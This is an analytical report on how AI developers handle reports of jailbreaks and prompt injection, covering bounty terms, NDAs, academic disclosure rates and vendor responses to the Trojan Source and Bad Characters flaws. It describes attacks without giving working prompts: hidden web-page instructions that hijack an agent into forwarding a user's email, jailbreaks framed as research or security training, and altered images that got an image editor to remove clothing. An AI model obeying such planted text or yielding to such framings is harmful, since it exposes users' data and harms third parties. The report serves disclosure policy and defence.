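In 2023 and 2024, incidents occurred at about three times the rate expected if they were spread evenly over time. Policy mentions were at a little over twice their even rate, and papers were barely above theirs. The incident data begin earlier, and adding a few quiet years at the start of any series makes its later growth look steeper, so the comparison doesn't show that companies responded faster than the incidents occurred.

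A fairer comparison would use the same years for policies, papers and incidents. The policy data include eight months of 2025, while the other two series stop in December 2024. Removing 2025 would raise the share of policy changes made in 2023 and 2024 above 70%. For example, if the 70% refers to the 205 changes, it represents about 144 of them. If 40 of the others took place in 2025, the share without that year would be 87%. Removing the single change from 2018 would raise it slightly more. Policies would then be much more concentrated in 2023 and 2024 than papers over the same five years, which would strengthen that part of the comparison. The effect on the comparison with incidents is harder to predict, because cutting the years before 2020 would raise the incident share too.

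There is also a difference in what the numbers count. Each paper and each incident is new, but a vendor that changes its reward for the same AI flaw three times may add three changes to the policy data. Counting only first mentions is a rough way to check this. From the yearly figures, between 56% and 65% of the first mentions with a known year fell in 2023 and 2024, depending on how many of the seven vendors in 2023 were new. That is lower than 70% but still higher than the figure for papers. (The two figures for the number of papers, 260 in the abstract and 359 in the methods, add some uncertainty about the 46%.)

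Even a perfect comparison of growth would provide little evidence of how long the delay was. One would expect policies to appear mainly in 2023 and 2024 if vendors had ignored a decade of research, but also if they had responded to ChatGPT within a year or two of its release. Both may be true, since a company can respond quickly to a popular product after ignoring the papers that predicted its flaws.

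### From "has lagged" to "may"

The authors now make this claim more cautiously. Their September 2025 preprint said that the evolution of bounty policies "has lagged" behind research and real-world events. The abstract of the January 2026 version says only that vendors "may" address AI vulnerability disclosure later than academic research and incidents.

The rest of the January paper is less cautious than its abstract. In the conclusion, Piao and colleagues still say that vendors "have been slow" to revise their policies, and that the lag persists even where a vendor's own intellectual property is at stake. The abstract's wording fits the evidence better for the industry as a whole, but the conclusion's firmer wording is defensible for model extraction.

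The authors warn that trends in research and in society are hard to quantify, and that their timing results are less precise than their counts of current policies. They also note that their incident data depend heavily on media reports, which favour newsworthy failures such as misinformation. If a company fixes a technical flaw quietly or never notices the attacker, no incident appears in the database. The papers the authors studied come from security conferences and so leave out much of the research on discrimination and psychological harm.

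Their main reservation is that a vendor may accept AI flaws under general terms written without AI in mind. By the usual calculation, a vendor that never updated such a policy has an infinite lag, although it might have accepted the first report of a prompt injection that exposed customer data. The same policy would probably not have covered someone who copied a model through ordinary queries. How much a late mention matters therefore depends on the attack. The best evidence of what a vendor would have accepted is how it handled the reports it received.

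## How the largest AI developers treat jailbreaks and prompt injection

OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude reports of most jailbreaks, though OpenAI and Google accept some reports of prompt injection. The main exception is for universal jailbreaks that extract information about biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for these, but only from researchers who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to tell others what they find.

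### The rules side by side

| Programme and date | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Harmful output | Top reward | Secrecy and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | In scope if it hijacks a victim's agent at least half the time | Out of scope | Case by case, if it leads directly to harm and has a clear fix | $7,500 | Largely as for the Security Bug Bounty |
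| OpenAI Bio Bounty, July 2026 | Not its subject | Universal ones only | Answers to set biology questions | $50,000 | NDA covers all findings |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty, rewards of November 2026 | Only with a verifiable effect on security | Out of scope | Out of scope | $172,000 with bonuses | Secret until OpenAI permits release, which it aims to do within 90 days |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Not its subject | Universal ones only | Answers to set biology questions | $35,000 | NDA, even after a fix |
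| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme, summer 2026 | Not its subject | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Help with cyberattacks | None | No NDA; publication after agreeing the timing |
| Google, July 2025 and August 2026 | In scope | Out of scope | Feedback buttons in the product | | |
| Meta, July 2025 and August 2026 | Privacy or security issues only | Out of scope | Out of scope | | |
| SpaceXAI, August 2026 | Unclear, since "model issues" are out of scope | Out of scope | By email | | |

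The scope and secrecy terms for OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty come from an older version of OpenAI's rules, written when the top reward was $20,000. The last three rows are based on two outside sources, neither of which covers rewards or publication terms. One is a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety. The other is an August 2026 essay, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, in which Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers have nowhere safe to report dangerous jailbreaks.

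Neither account examines Microsoft's rules on jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues counted Microsoft among the nine vendors that actively encourage reports of AI flaws, but a company can encourage such reports and still refuse those about jailbreaks, as Google does.

Google directs people who find jailbreaks to the feedback tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could mark a single response as unsafe, but they could not describe the method that produced it and received no acknowledgement. Google also has a separate form for legal complaints, but warns that submitting it does not guarantee any action. These tools may be good enough for someone who gets one offensive answer, but they are nearly useless to a researcher whose method works on hundreds of dangerous questions. SpaceXAI provides an email address for model issues, but Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal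 jailbreak there and got only an automated reply.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for harms that may not count as security vulnerabilities, including some prompt injection attacks on AI agents. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's web page might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's emails to a stranger. If the agent obeys, a researcher can report the flaw. The researcher has to show that the attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent, that the agent then does something harmful or leaks sensitive data, and that this happens in at least half of attempts.

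OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the number of attempts, which matters for attacks near the threshold. An attack that really works 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts, but only about a 3% chance of succeeding in at least 50 of 100.

OpenAI's 50% rule probably helps its staff confirm reports quickly, but it is a poor measure of danger because less reliable attacks can also do a lot of damage. If hidden text on a popular page works on one agent in ten, and 10,000 agents read the page, the attacker hijacks about 1,000 of them.

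OpenAI's safety and security teams jointly triage reports to the company's two bounty programs and can move a report from one to the other. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a researcher can earn the top reward of $7,500 only by reporting a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and including clear steps for fixing or limiting it.

The programme also covers some problems that mainly hurt OpenAI, such as ways for users to evade a ban and model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning.

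OpenAI treats general jailbreaks as out of scope. Its examples are jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine, which few people would want a company to pay for. Many other jailbreaks are more harmful than these but less harmful than help with biological weapons. For example, the older security rules also exclude getting a model to write malicious code, which could do real damage. Under the March rules, OpenAI may make an exception when a flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but a researcher can't know in advance whether a malware jailbreak would qualify.

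OpenAI has run a series of private bounty campaigns on biological risk. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got a model to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 for a team that needed several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same rewards that August, but the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five. That July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. It is still private, and researchers have to apply.

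In November 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards in its Security Bug Bounty. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. OpenAI also now pays more for reports with a reliable demonstration and gives bonuses to researchers who keep submitting good reports. The article mentions no change to the Safety Bug Bounty or to the exclusion of jailbreaks.

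The new rewards widen the difference between OpenAI's programmes. The safety programme pays at most $7,500 for the most severe agent hijacking, a quarter of the ordinary maximum for a critical security flaw. A researcher whose attack exposes another user's data therefore has a strong reason to present it as a security flaw. Typical payments are much smaller than these maximums. Shortly after the Safety Bug Bounty opened, the news site DIGIT found that the programme had paid two rewards averaging $500, while payments in the security programme had averaged about $591 over the previous three months.

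### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic runs a closed programme for biological jailbreaks and an open one for cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of the closed programme, which pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for blocking requests for weapons information. Accepted researchers sign an NDA and receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a model with the same protections as Anthropic's latest one. Anthropic then grades the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric, at its sole discretion.

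Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this programme as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's 2025 bounty did test a system designed to block information about all four, but the March 2026 terms mention only biological threats. A researcher who can extract instructions for a chemical weapon but not answers to the biology questions may have nothing to submit.

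Anthropic's open programme covers jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic announced it with a draft scale for rating the severity of such jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but anyone can submit one without an NDA. Researchers may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors.

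Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the two programmes differ so much because of outside pressure. Within days of Fable 5's launch, the US government reportedly suspended access to it over an alleged cyber jailbreak, which gave Anthropic a strong incentive to show that it had a credible way to receive reports of jailbreaks. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's promise of a new reporting programme in its story on the lifting of export controls on the model.

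Anthropic's own account of the jailbreak also gives the claim some support. In its announcement that Fable 5 would return, Anthropic said that many less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. One of the vulnerabilities came with a demonstration of how to exploit it, and every model the company tested could produce that too. If so, the jailbreak itself was fairly minor, and the government's reaction is a better explanation for the new programme than the danger was. (Anthropic did have an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor.)

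Pressure is a weaker explanation for the programme's generous terms because Anthropic had offered similar terms before. Its general disclosure policy already supported researchers' right to publish, asked only to coordinate the timing, and encouraged them to report shared flaws to other AI companies. Anthropic replaced that policy with a new bug bounty in May, before Fable 5 came out (Anthropic, 2026).

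That older policy invited reports of jailbreaks by email but excluded "adversarial testing of our models" from its scope, so researchers could reasonably have wondered whether the safe harbour applied to them. The cyber programme seems to extend Anthropic's usual publication terms to one kind of jailbreak. Government pressure may well have prompted this, but Anthropic may also keep its biology programme closed because it thinks a leaked biological jailbreak would do more harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that severity explains the difference, but they give no evidence from inside the company.

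### Do jailbreaks belong in bug bounties?

Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a good reason to keep reports of a swearing chatbot away from a security team, but it doesn't apply when the chatbot's answer helps the user hurt other people, for example with a chemical weapon, because the harm then extends beyond the session.

Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, so a jailbreak that works for a researcher may fail when the company tries it. OpenAI already handles this problem in its own programmes by accepting agent hijackings that work half the time and testing biological jailbreaks on a fixed list of questions. Companies could set a similar standard for other jailbreaks and reject only the reports that fail it, instead of excluding the whole category.

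The most serious objection to treating jailbreaks as ordinary security bugs is that a company can't patch them one at a time, because a slightly different prompt may still work after one is blocked. The older version of OpenAI's security rules says that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Google has said that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines.

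Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, one report could help a developer fix far more than one prompt. For example, a report showing that a model answers dangerous questions written in a simple code could help block many similar codes. But they make the point in a single sentence, without figures, and don't say how many classes of jailbreak can be blocked this way.

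Other evidence in their essay makes the problem look harder. Research by one of them combined simple techniques that were already public and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If many of these share a weakness, a developer might need only a few examples to fix most of them. If they don't, the developer would have to deal with a long series of separate attacks. The number of jailbreaks found doesn't show which is the case.

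Cost may be a practical reason to limit bounties, since a hundred universal jailbreaks at $50,000 each would total $5 million. OpenAI's earlier campaigns avoided this problem by promising the full reward only for the first success. Anthropic requires each jailbreak to be new, which works only if its staff can tell a new method from a variation on an old one.

A company that learns of a jailbreak can watch for people using it, restrict a dangerous feature or delay a release, even if it has no complete fix. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently see some value in learning of jailbreaks, since they pay for universal ones in biology.

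A company can also accept reports without paying for them. Under its older rules, OpenAI directs jailbreak reports to a feedback form and extends safe harbour to research on model issues that follows the rules. It may also reward academic research on model safety in very limited cases, and it provides an address for submitting papers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that outside the bounty programmes "there is no safe disclosure method" is therefore a little too broad. Their complaint that feedback forms rarely get a serious finding to the right people is more convincing because they have tried to report findings this way.

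One author, Barton-Cooper, is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The other, Gleave, is chief executive of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Both know the reporting process first-hand, but people like them would also benefit from more open and better-paid programmes. Gleave's experience is probably the stronger evidence of a general problem. He has contacts at many developers, but says they still dispute the severity of his organisation's findings and don't guarantee to act on them.

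They also suspect that companies are reluctant to accept reports because they fear lawsuits. A written record that a company knew about a dangerous jailbreak could help someone who later sues it for negligence. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, although OpenAI later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that this worry affects how any company handles jailbreak reports.

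### What non-disclosure agreements protect

Publishing a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to produce a biological weapon is dangerous until the developer has fixed it. An NDA gives the company a legal remedy if a researcher publishes early. It also protects the test questions, which would be much less useful if future participants could prepare for them, and details that could help someone bypass the filters.

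Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they took part, but they need express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's terms for its April 2026 campaign put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA. By contrast, OpenAI aimed to let researchers in its ordinary security programme publish within 90 days of their report.

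If a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT and submits it to Anthropic's biology programme, Anthropic can protect Claude, but the researcher can't warn OpenAI without Anthropic's consent. Submitting to OpenAI first would create the same problem in reverse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous, but Anthropic's published wording seems fairly clear that the researcher needs consent, which the company could easily give if asked. In its older disclosure policy, Anthropic promised never to restrict reports about similar flaws in other companies' services.

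OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can share information about vulnerabilities with each other under an agreement made through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But a researcher who reports a vulnerability to one company can't check whether the warning reached the others, and a developer outside the agreement may never receive it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that, in practice, the NDAs protect companies' reputations more than the public. A company may well prefer that nobody hears how often its safeguards fail. But there is also a safety argument for keeping some details secret after a fix, because the same prompt may still work on another company's model. That is a reason to withhold the prompt from the public, but not from the other company, which needs to fix the flaw.

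One proposed compromise is for NDAs to cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected vendors. This would keep most of the protection and remove the most harmful restriction. Companies would still have to decide how much detail to allow in a general description, since even the name of a technique may be enough for a skilled attacker.

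NDAs may also discourage the people that companies most want to attract. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company about its own flaws, especially without a guarantee of payment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report similar complaints on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 campaign, including one from a user interested in the work who said the NDA was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many researchers stayed away. The disincentive is clearer for academics, because a finding they can never publish does little for their careers.

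### An outside grading

The Future of Life Institute compares AI developers' practices on a list of indicators, and a panel of outside experts on AI and governance gives the developers letter grades. In July 2025, one indicator was whether a company had a bounty for universal jailbreaks, and only Anthropic did among the seven developers compared. Google and Meta had bounties that excluded jailbreaks, and OpenAI had offered safety researchers early access to models without announcing any payment. OpenAI's entry soon went out of date because the company opened applications for its first $25,000 biology bounty campaign that same month.

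Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the institute's summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. A C+ in this category indicates "little external input" and tests of uneven quality. The grade covers much more than how a company handles outside reports, which is presumably why Google, which excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, received the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for them.

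## Whether academic authors report their attacks to vendors

It is hard to know how often academic authors report their attacks to vendors, because outsiders learn of a private report only if the authors or the vendor mention it. The most direct evidence comes from *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), which examined 80 papers about attacks on language technology and defences against them. It found none whose authors said they had told a vendor before publishing.

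### The 80 papers

The papers date from 2019 to 2024 and come from the ACL Anthology, an archive of peer-reviewed research on natural-language processing (NLP). Lent and colleagues searched it for "security" with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model so that it misbehaves whenever it sees a chosen trigger. Inversion means recovering private text from the numbers a model uses to represent it. The sample includes 70 of the roughly 200 security papers that a separate search found at the main NLP conferences.

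The researchers classified each paper as an attack, a defence or both from its title and abstract. They looked for a discussion of ethics in the sections most likely to contain one, then searched the whole text for "ethic". For coordinated disclosure, they checked the introduction, conclusion, ethics and limitations sections and footnotes, then searched for "disclose", "contact", "reach", "communicate" and "company". They also followed the papers' code links to check whether they led to any code.

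Forty-one papers (51%) did not discuss ethics, and 29 (36%) had no usable code. Of those 29, five linked to an empty repository or a dead page. The table splits the results by kind of paper, using the full list in the appendix.

| | Papers with an attack (50) | Papers with only a defence (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors declare coordinated disclosure | 0 | 0 |
| No discussion of ethics | 23 (46%) | 18 (60%) |
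| No usable code | 14 (28%) | 15 (50%) |

Lent and colleagues count missing code as a failing, because busy defenders need it to test their own systems. Defence papers lack code more often than attack papers do, so fear of helping attackers is unlikely to be the main reason authors withhold it, though it might be a good reason in some cases.

### What the zero means

Lent and colleagues conclude that NLP security lacks a culture of coordinated disclosure. They may well be right, but the count of zero is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

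Thirty of the papers present only a defence, so most of their authors probably had no new attack to report. Many of the other papers attack small models that the researchers trained themselves, or BERT and RoBERTa, older models that anyone can download. Lent and colleagues think authors could still have reported their attacks to Google and Meta, which released those two models. But Google can't do much about an attack on a copy of BERT that a student has trained to sort film reviews.

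The search terms also left out "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", the attacks most often aimed at commercial chatbots and agents. The sample excludes preprints, where a lot of attack research appears.

Some of the papers studied commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but don't say whether the vendors were told. These papers matter most, but it is unclear how many there are because the survey's chart of models groups GPT-3.5 with free models such as GPT-2.

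The number makes a big difference. Suppose that n papers had a vendor worth telling, and that a share r of authors in that position report their attack and say so in the paper. The chance that none of the n papers mentions a report is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest r that is reasonably compatible with a count of zero:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 50 attack papers had a vendor to tell, r is at most about 6%. If only ten did, it could be as high as 26%. (The calculation treats the papers as a random sample, which is only roughly true.)

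Authors may also have reported an attack without saying so in the paper. The search terms did not include "report" or "notify", so the researchers could have missed a sentence such as "we notified Google" in an appendix. There are probably few such cases, since they had already checked the sections where authors usually mention disclosure.

### Obstacles to reporting

Lent and colleagues discuss three reasons why coordinated disclosure is harder for language models than for ordinary software. The first is that a model can't simply be patched, and retraining it may cost too much. When researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public image dataset used to train image generators, the dataset's creators took it offline. But companies that had already trained models on it had to choose between retraining them and accepting the risk. Even if a company doesn't retrain its model,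 a report lets it warn its users.

The second obstacle is that an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may have no maintainer. Lent and colleagues suggest emailing the model's creators or posting a notice on the site that hosts it, such as GitHub or Hugging Face. These are sensible suggestions, but a public notice also informs attackers, and a private email doesn't reach people who have already downloaded the model.

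The third reason is scale. NLP researchers are expected to test their methods on many models and languages, while disclosure involves writing to each organisation and answering its questions. This is a serious burden for someone who has tested models from forty organisations, but a much weaker excuse for someone who has tested the products of three large companies.

Lent and colleagues recommend telling the vendor 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. Peer review usually takes at least that long, so authors who report an attack on the day they submit their paper would rarely have to delay publication. Authors who want to post a preprint immediately would have to wait.

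### When the type of attack is already known

Some authors tell the people affected even when no company is involved. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, broke 13 published defences against adversarial examples. Before submitting the paper, the team contacted each defence's authors and offered them code or examples to check the results. All but one replied, and those who did acknowledged that the attacks worked. Unlike a vendor report, which gives a company time to protect customers, this contact mainly gave the defences' authors a chance to dispute the findings.

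By contrast, Harry Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, did not report attacks on three commercial models to their vendors. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used one language model to attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in conversations of up to ten rounds. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. The successful prompts presented harmful requests as academic research, network testing or security training. Owiredu-Ashley argued that such disguises were already widely known and that "no novel technical vulnerability was identified".

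But the paper also withholds the exact prompts, because they might help attackers in ways that a general description would not. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, because wording that would give an attacker something beyond the published literature would give the vendor something too. Anthropic presumably knew that academic disguises sometimes work, but it may not have known that a particular prompt got Claude, on the first attempt, to write a complete script for flooding a server with traffic. With the prompt, it could have checked whether its filters caught similar requests.

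A better argument for not reporting is that Owiredu-Ashley ran only one conversation for each combination of model and harmful task, so the results don't show how reliably any prompt works. OpenAI and Google also exclude most jailbreaks from their bounties, so a report might have gone no further than a feedback form.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, also used a well-known technique, but they did report their results. They used a method from 2016 to make small changes to images so that commercial models would misidentify them. In one test, xAI's image editor refused every request to remove clothing from AI-generated pictures of women. After the researchers altered the pictures so that the system took the women for men, it accepted 81% of the requests. Although the technique was a decade old, xAI may not have known that it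 defeated this safeguard.

Zhang and colleagues reported their attack to xAI (now SpaceXAI) on 3 February 2026 and offered a two-month embargo, but received no response. They say they chose xAI because it ran the most prominent affected product, the Grok chatbot on the social network X. Their disclosure statement doesn't mention any report to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, though their attack also worked on those companies' models. One of Google's models accepted 86% of requests to edit altered photographs of public figures, which it normally refuses. The researchers must have continued testing after the report to xAI, since they tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two days later.

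A report about a known type of attack can be useful to a vendor if it shows a new consequence or contains working examples the vendor lacks. Reporting only that the model is vulnerable to a widely known attack is much less useful.

The good examples may not be typical of the field, because all four papers share an author, Florian Tramèr. He co-wrote the 2016 paper on model extraction, the 2020 and 2026 papers, and the one positive example that Lent and colleagues give from outside their sample, in which researchers stole part of an OpenAI model and reported the attack before publishing. These papers are better evidence of one group's habits than of a general norm.

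### What conferences ask of authors

Security conferences have a stronger tradition of disclosure. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Of these, 257 (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, while 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics. Most of those 839 contained proofs, system designs or similar work and reported no specific vulnerability.

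| | NLP security papers, 2019–2024 | Papers at four security conferences, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 80 | 1,154 |
| Discuss ethics | 49% | 27% |
| Mention disclosure | 0% | 22% |

The comparison is rough because the security papers cover topics from cryptography to web browsers and more often describe flaws in products with an obvious vendor. Still, the NLP papers discuss ethics more often than the security papers do, and disclosure less often. All 39 NLP papers that discuss ethics omit disclosure, so requiring a general ethics statement may do little to increase reporting.

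In 2024, none of the four security conferences required authors to discuss ethics. IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security set out expectations for disclosing vulnerabilities, while CCS gave minimal guidance. USENIX Security required a discussion of ethics for 2025 and published guidelines for it. No one seems to have repeated either count for papers from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the rule has led to more disclosure. Neither study covers the large machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where the 13 defences broken in 2020 appeared.

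A more specific rule might work better. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) proposes that authors state what they have done to disclose a vulnerability and when they will do the rest. Authors who don't plan to disclose would have to explain why. Owiredu-Ashley's explanation would have met the requirement to give a reason, and reviewers could have questioned that reason. The NLP papers on GPT-3.5 would have had to include a statement about disclosure.

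Reviewers mostly have to rely on authors' own statements about whether they reported an attack to the vendor. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers, one of whom said that a reviewer can judge only whether a paper addresses the ethical issues, not whether the research was ethical. University ethics boards are unlikely to check disclosure either, because they mainly protect human participants and may decline to review a plan for disclosing a software flaw or lack the expertise to judge it.

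Submitting a paper before telling the vendor can also create a dilemma for reviewers. Lent and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a company's employee reviews an anonymous paper that reveals a severe flaw in the company's software. Warning the company would protect its users but breach the authors' confidence. The dilemma would not arise if the authors had already told the company.

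### How researchers experience disclosure

No one seems to have surveyed a large sample of academics about how AI vendors treat their reports. The available evidence comes from interviews, consultations and researchers' accounts of their own cases.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 researchers from across computer security and privacy. All had agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably cared about it more than most. Some found disclosure straightforward. Others struggled to work out who was responsible for a piece of software, particularly open-source software, or to find an email address in time to meet a deadline.

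AI researchers seem to have similar difficulties. For *FLARE-AI*, Shayne Longpre and his co-authors consulted 49 experts, including 14 academics, between June and August 2025. Many of the researchers who find flaws in AI systems did not know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, though the paper doesn't say how many. They were also less likely than software security experts to know about organisations such as CERT that help coordinate disclosure. Researchers repeatedly asked the team where to report flaws that affected several developers. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) says it is unclear how well academic security researchers know the support available for large-scale disclosure.

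Finding the right address does not guarantee a response. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a non-AI study of services that leaked users' data through links in text messages, gives an unusually detailed account of trying to report flaws. Only five of the vulnerable services had a section on their security policy, and only two of those had a page for reporting bugs. One service invited encrypted reports but supplied a key that had expired nearly three years earlier. In another case, the researchers spent about 15 minutes on the phone explaining the flaw to a representative and then a manager, who promised to follow up and never did.

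*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that security researchers still face legal and reputational attacks over their work, and that some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings, but it gives no figures for how common this is. Threats may deter more researchers than they target, since even a few well-known cases could discourage a doctoral student who has no lawyer. Under US Justice Department guidelines in place since 2022, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the guidelines are not law and don't bind companies, so researchers still need a safe harbour in the company's own policy.

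## What vendors did after attacks were reported or published

In 2021, Cambridge University computer scientists including Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson reported two related flaws to two different industries. Both flaws involve characters that people can't see, or mistake for others, but that change what a computer reads. One, which the researchers named Trojan Source, can make malicious source code look harmless to the person checking it. The other, Bad Characters, affects ordinary text and can make a system mistranslate a sentence or miss hate speech.

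The researchers told 19 suppliers of software tools about Trojan Source and four suppliers of large language-processing systems about Bad Characters. Most of the software tool suppliers acted, though some needed prodding. In 2022, the researchers wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog, that only Google had acted on Bad Characters, and that they had heard Microsoft was working on a fix. The two disclosures are the closest thing to an experiment on whether companies treat AI flaws differently, because the same people reported similar flaws in the same year.

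### The software suppliers

*Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes both disclosures in detail. Between 25 July and 4 August 2021, Boucher's team sent a two-page summary of Trojan Source, with suggested fixes, to 13 companies and open-source projects. Later additions, some by the coordination centre CERT/CC, brought the total to 19. The team published on 1 November, 99 days after the first report. By then, two recipients had tried the attack in public.

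Five of the first 13 recipients took reports through HackerOne or Bugcrowd. These platforms often replied within hours, but their staff closed many reports as harmless. An engineer later told the team that the platforms follow scopes their customers write, and Boucher concludes that the platforms are likely to dismiss new kinds of flaw. This is some of the best evidence that a policy's wording affects what happens to a report, although it concerns ordinary software rather than AI.

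The team usually got past this obstacle by asking for one of the company's own employees to review the report. When companies with their own reporting systems ignored a report, the team wrote to people it already knew there. A researcher without such contacts might have got fewer patches.

Nine of the first 13 recipients had bug bounty programs. Five paid, with amounts ranging from $525 to $5,000 and totaling $11,232. Two of those five had refused at first. Two of the later recipients also had bounty programs, but neither paid.

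| Kind of product | Added protection | Declined or made no firm commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting sites | GitHub, Bitbucket, GitLab | None named |
| Code editors | Visual Studio Code, Emacs; in part Visual Studio and Sublime Text | None named |
| Programming languages and compilers | Rust, GCC, Julia; in part LLVM | Java, Node.js, Python, Go, C# |

Many of these patches were ready on the day of publication, but Julia's developers had no advance warning and acted after reading the published paper. Some patches were narrow. GitHub and Bitbucket, for example, now reveal characters that reverse text direction, but not invisible characters or lookalike letters.

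Oracle closed the report about Java as "Not a Bug" because the attack fools the people who review code, and Oracle doesn't supply their review tools. The Node.js team added that a false alarm in its language would appear only when someone ran the program. False alarms are a reasonable worry, because when GitHub searched more than a billion code submissions for signs of the attack, 98.8% of the 7,444 matches were harmless. But with only about seven matches per million submissions, most programmers would never see a warning.

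The researchers may have lost a place at a conference by keeping to the agreed publication date. Their paper was under review at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy when that date arrived, and a conference chair gave them written permission to go ahead. The reviewers then rejected the paper, partly because the publicity had revealed who wrote it. USENIX Security later accepted it.

### The language-processing suppliers

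More than two years after the reports about Bad Characters, Boucher found almost no changes except at Google. Google Translate had apparently become resistant to invisible characters and lookalike letters, but not to characters that change the direction of text. The fix he had heard about at Microsoft either hadn't arrived or wasn't visible from outside.

Boucher suggests several reasons for the difference. Retraining a large model is expensive, data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches than systems programmers are, and the press took much less interest in Bad Characters. The cost of retraining probably explains less than it seems to, because one of the fixes his team proposed, cleaning up text before it reaches the model, requires no retraining.

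The researchers also reported the two flaws differently. The software suppliers received formal reports, a common deadline and eventually CVE numbers, which Boucher says clearly increased the attention his reports got. For Bad Characters, the team wrote to contacts at the companies because it didn't expect bug bounties to accept flaws in machine learning. Some of the difference in vendors' responses may therefore come from how the flaws were reported rather than from the products. Disclosure policies would still be partly responsible, because the researchers avoided formal channels based on what they assumed the policies covered.

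Teams at the same company sometimes responded differently. Microsoft protected Visual Studio Code but gave the researchers no commitment about its programming language, C#. Google partly fixed Translate, an AI product, but gave no commitment about its programming language, Go.

Four suppliers are also too few to show much by themselves. The blog says only that "most" of the software teams acted, so suppose that 14 of the 19 did. Together with Google, 15 of the 23 suppliers would then have acted. If AI made no difference, the chance of finding at most one of those 15 among the four language-processing suppliers would be

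P = [C(8,4) + 15 × C(8,3)] / C(23,4) ≈ 0.10

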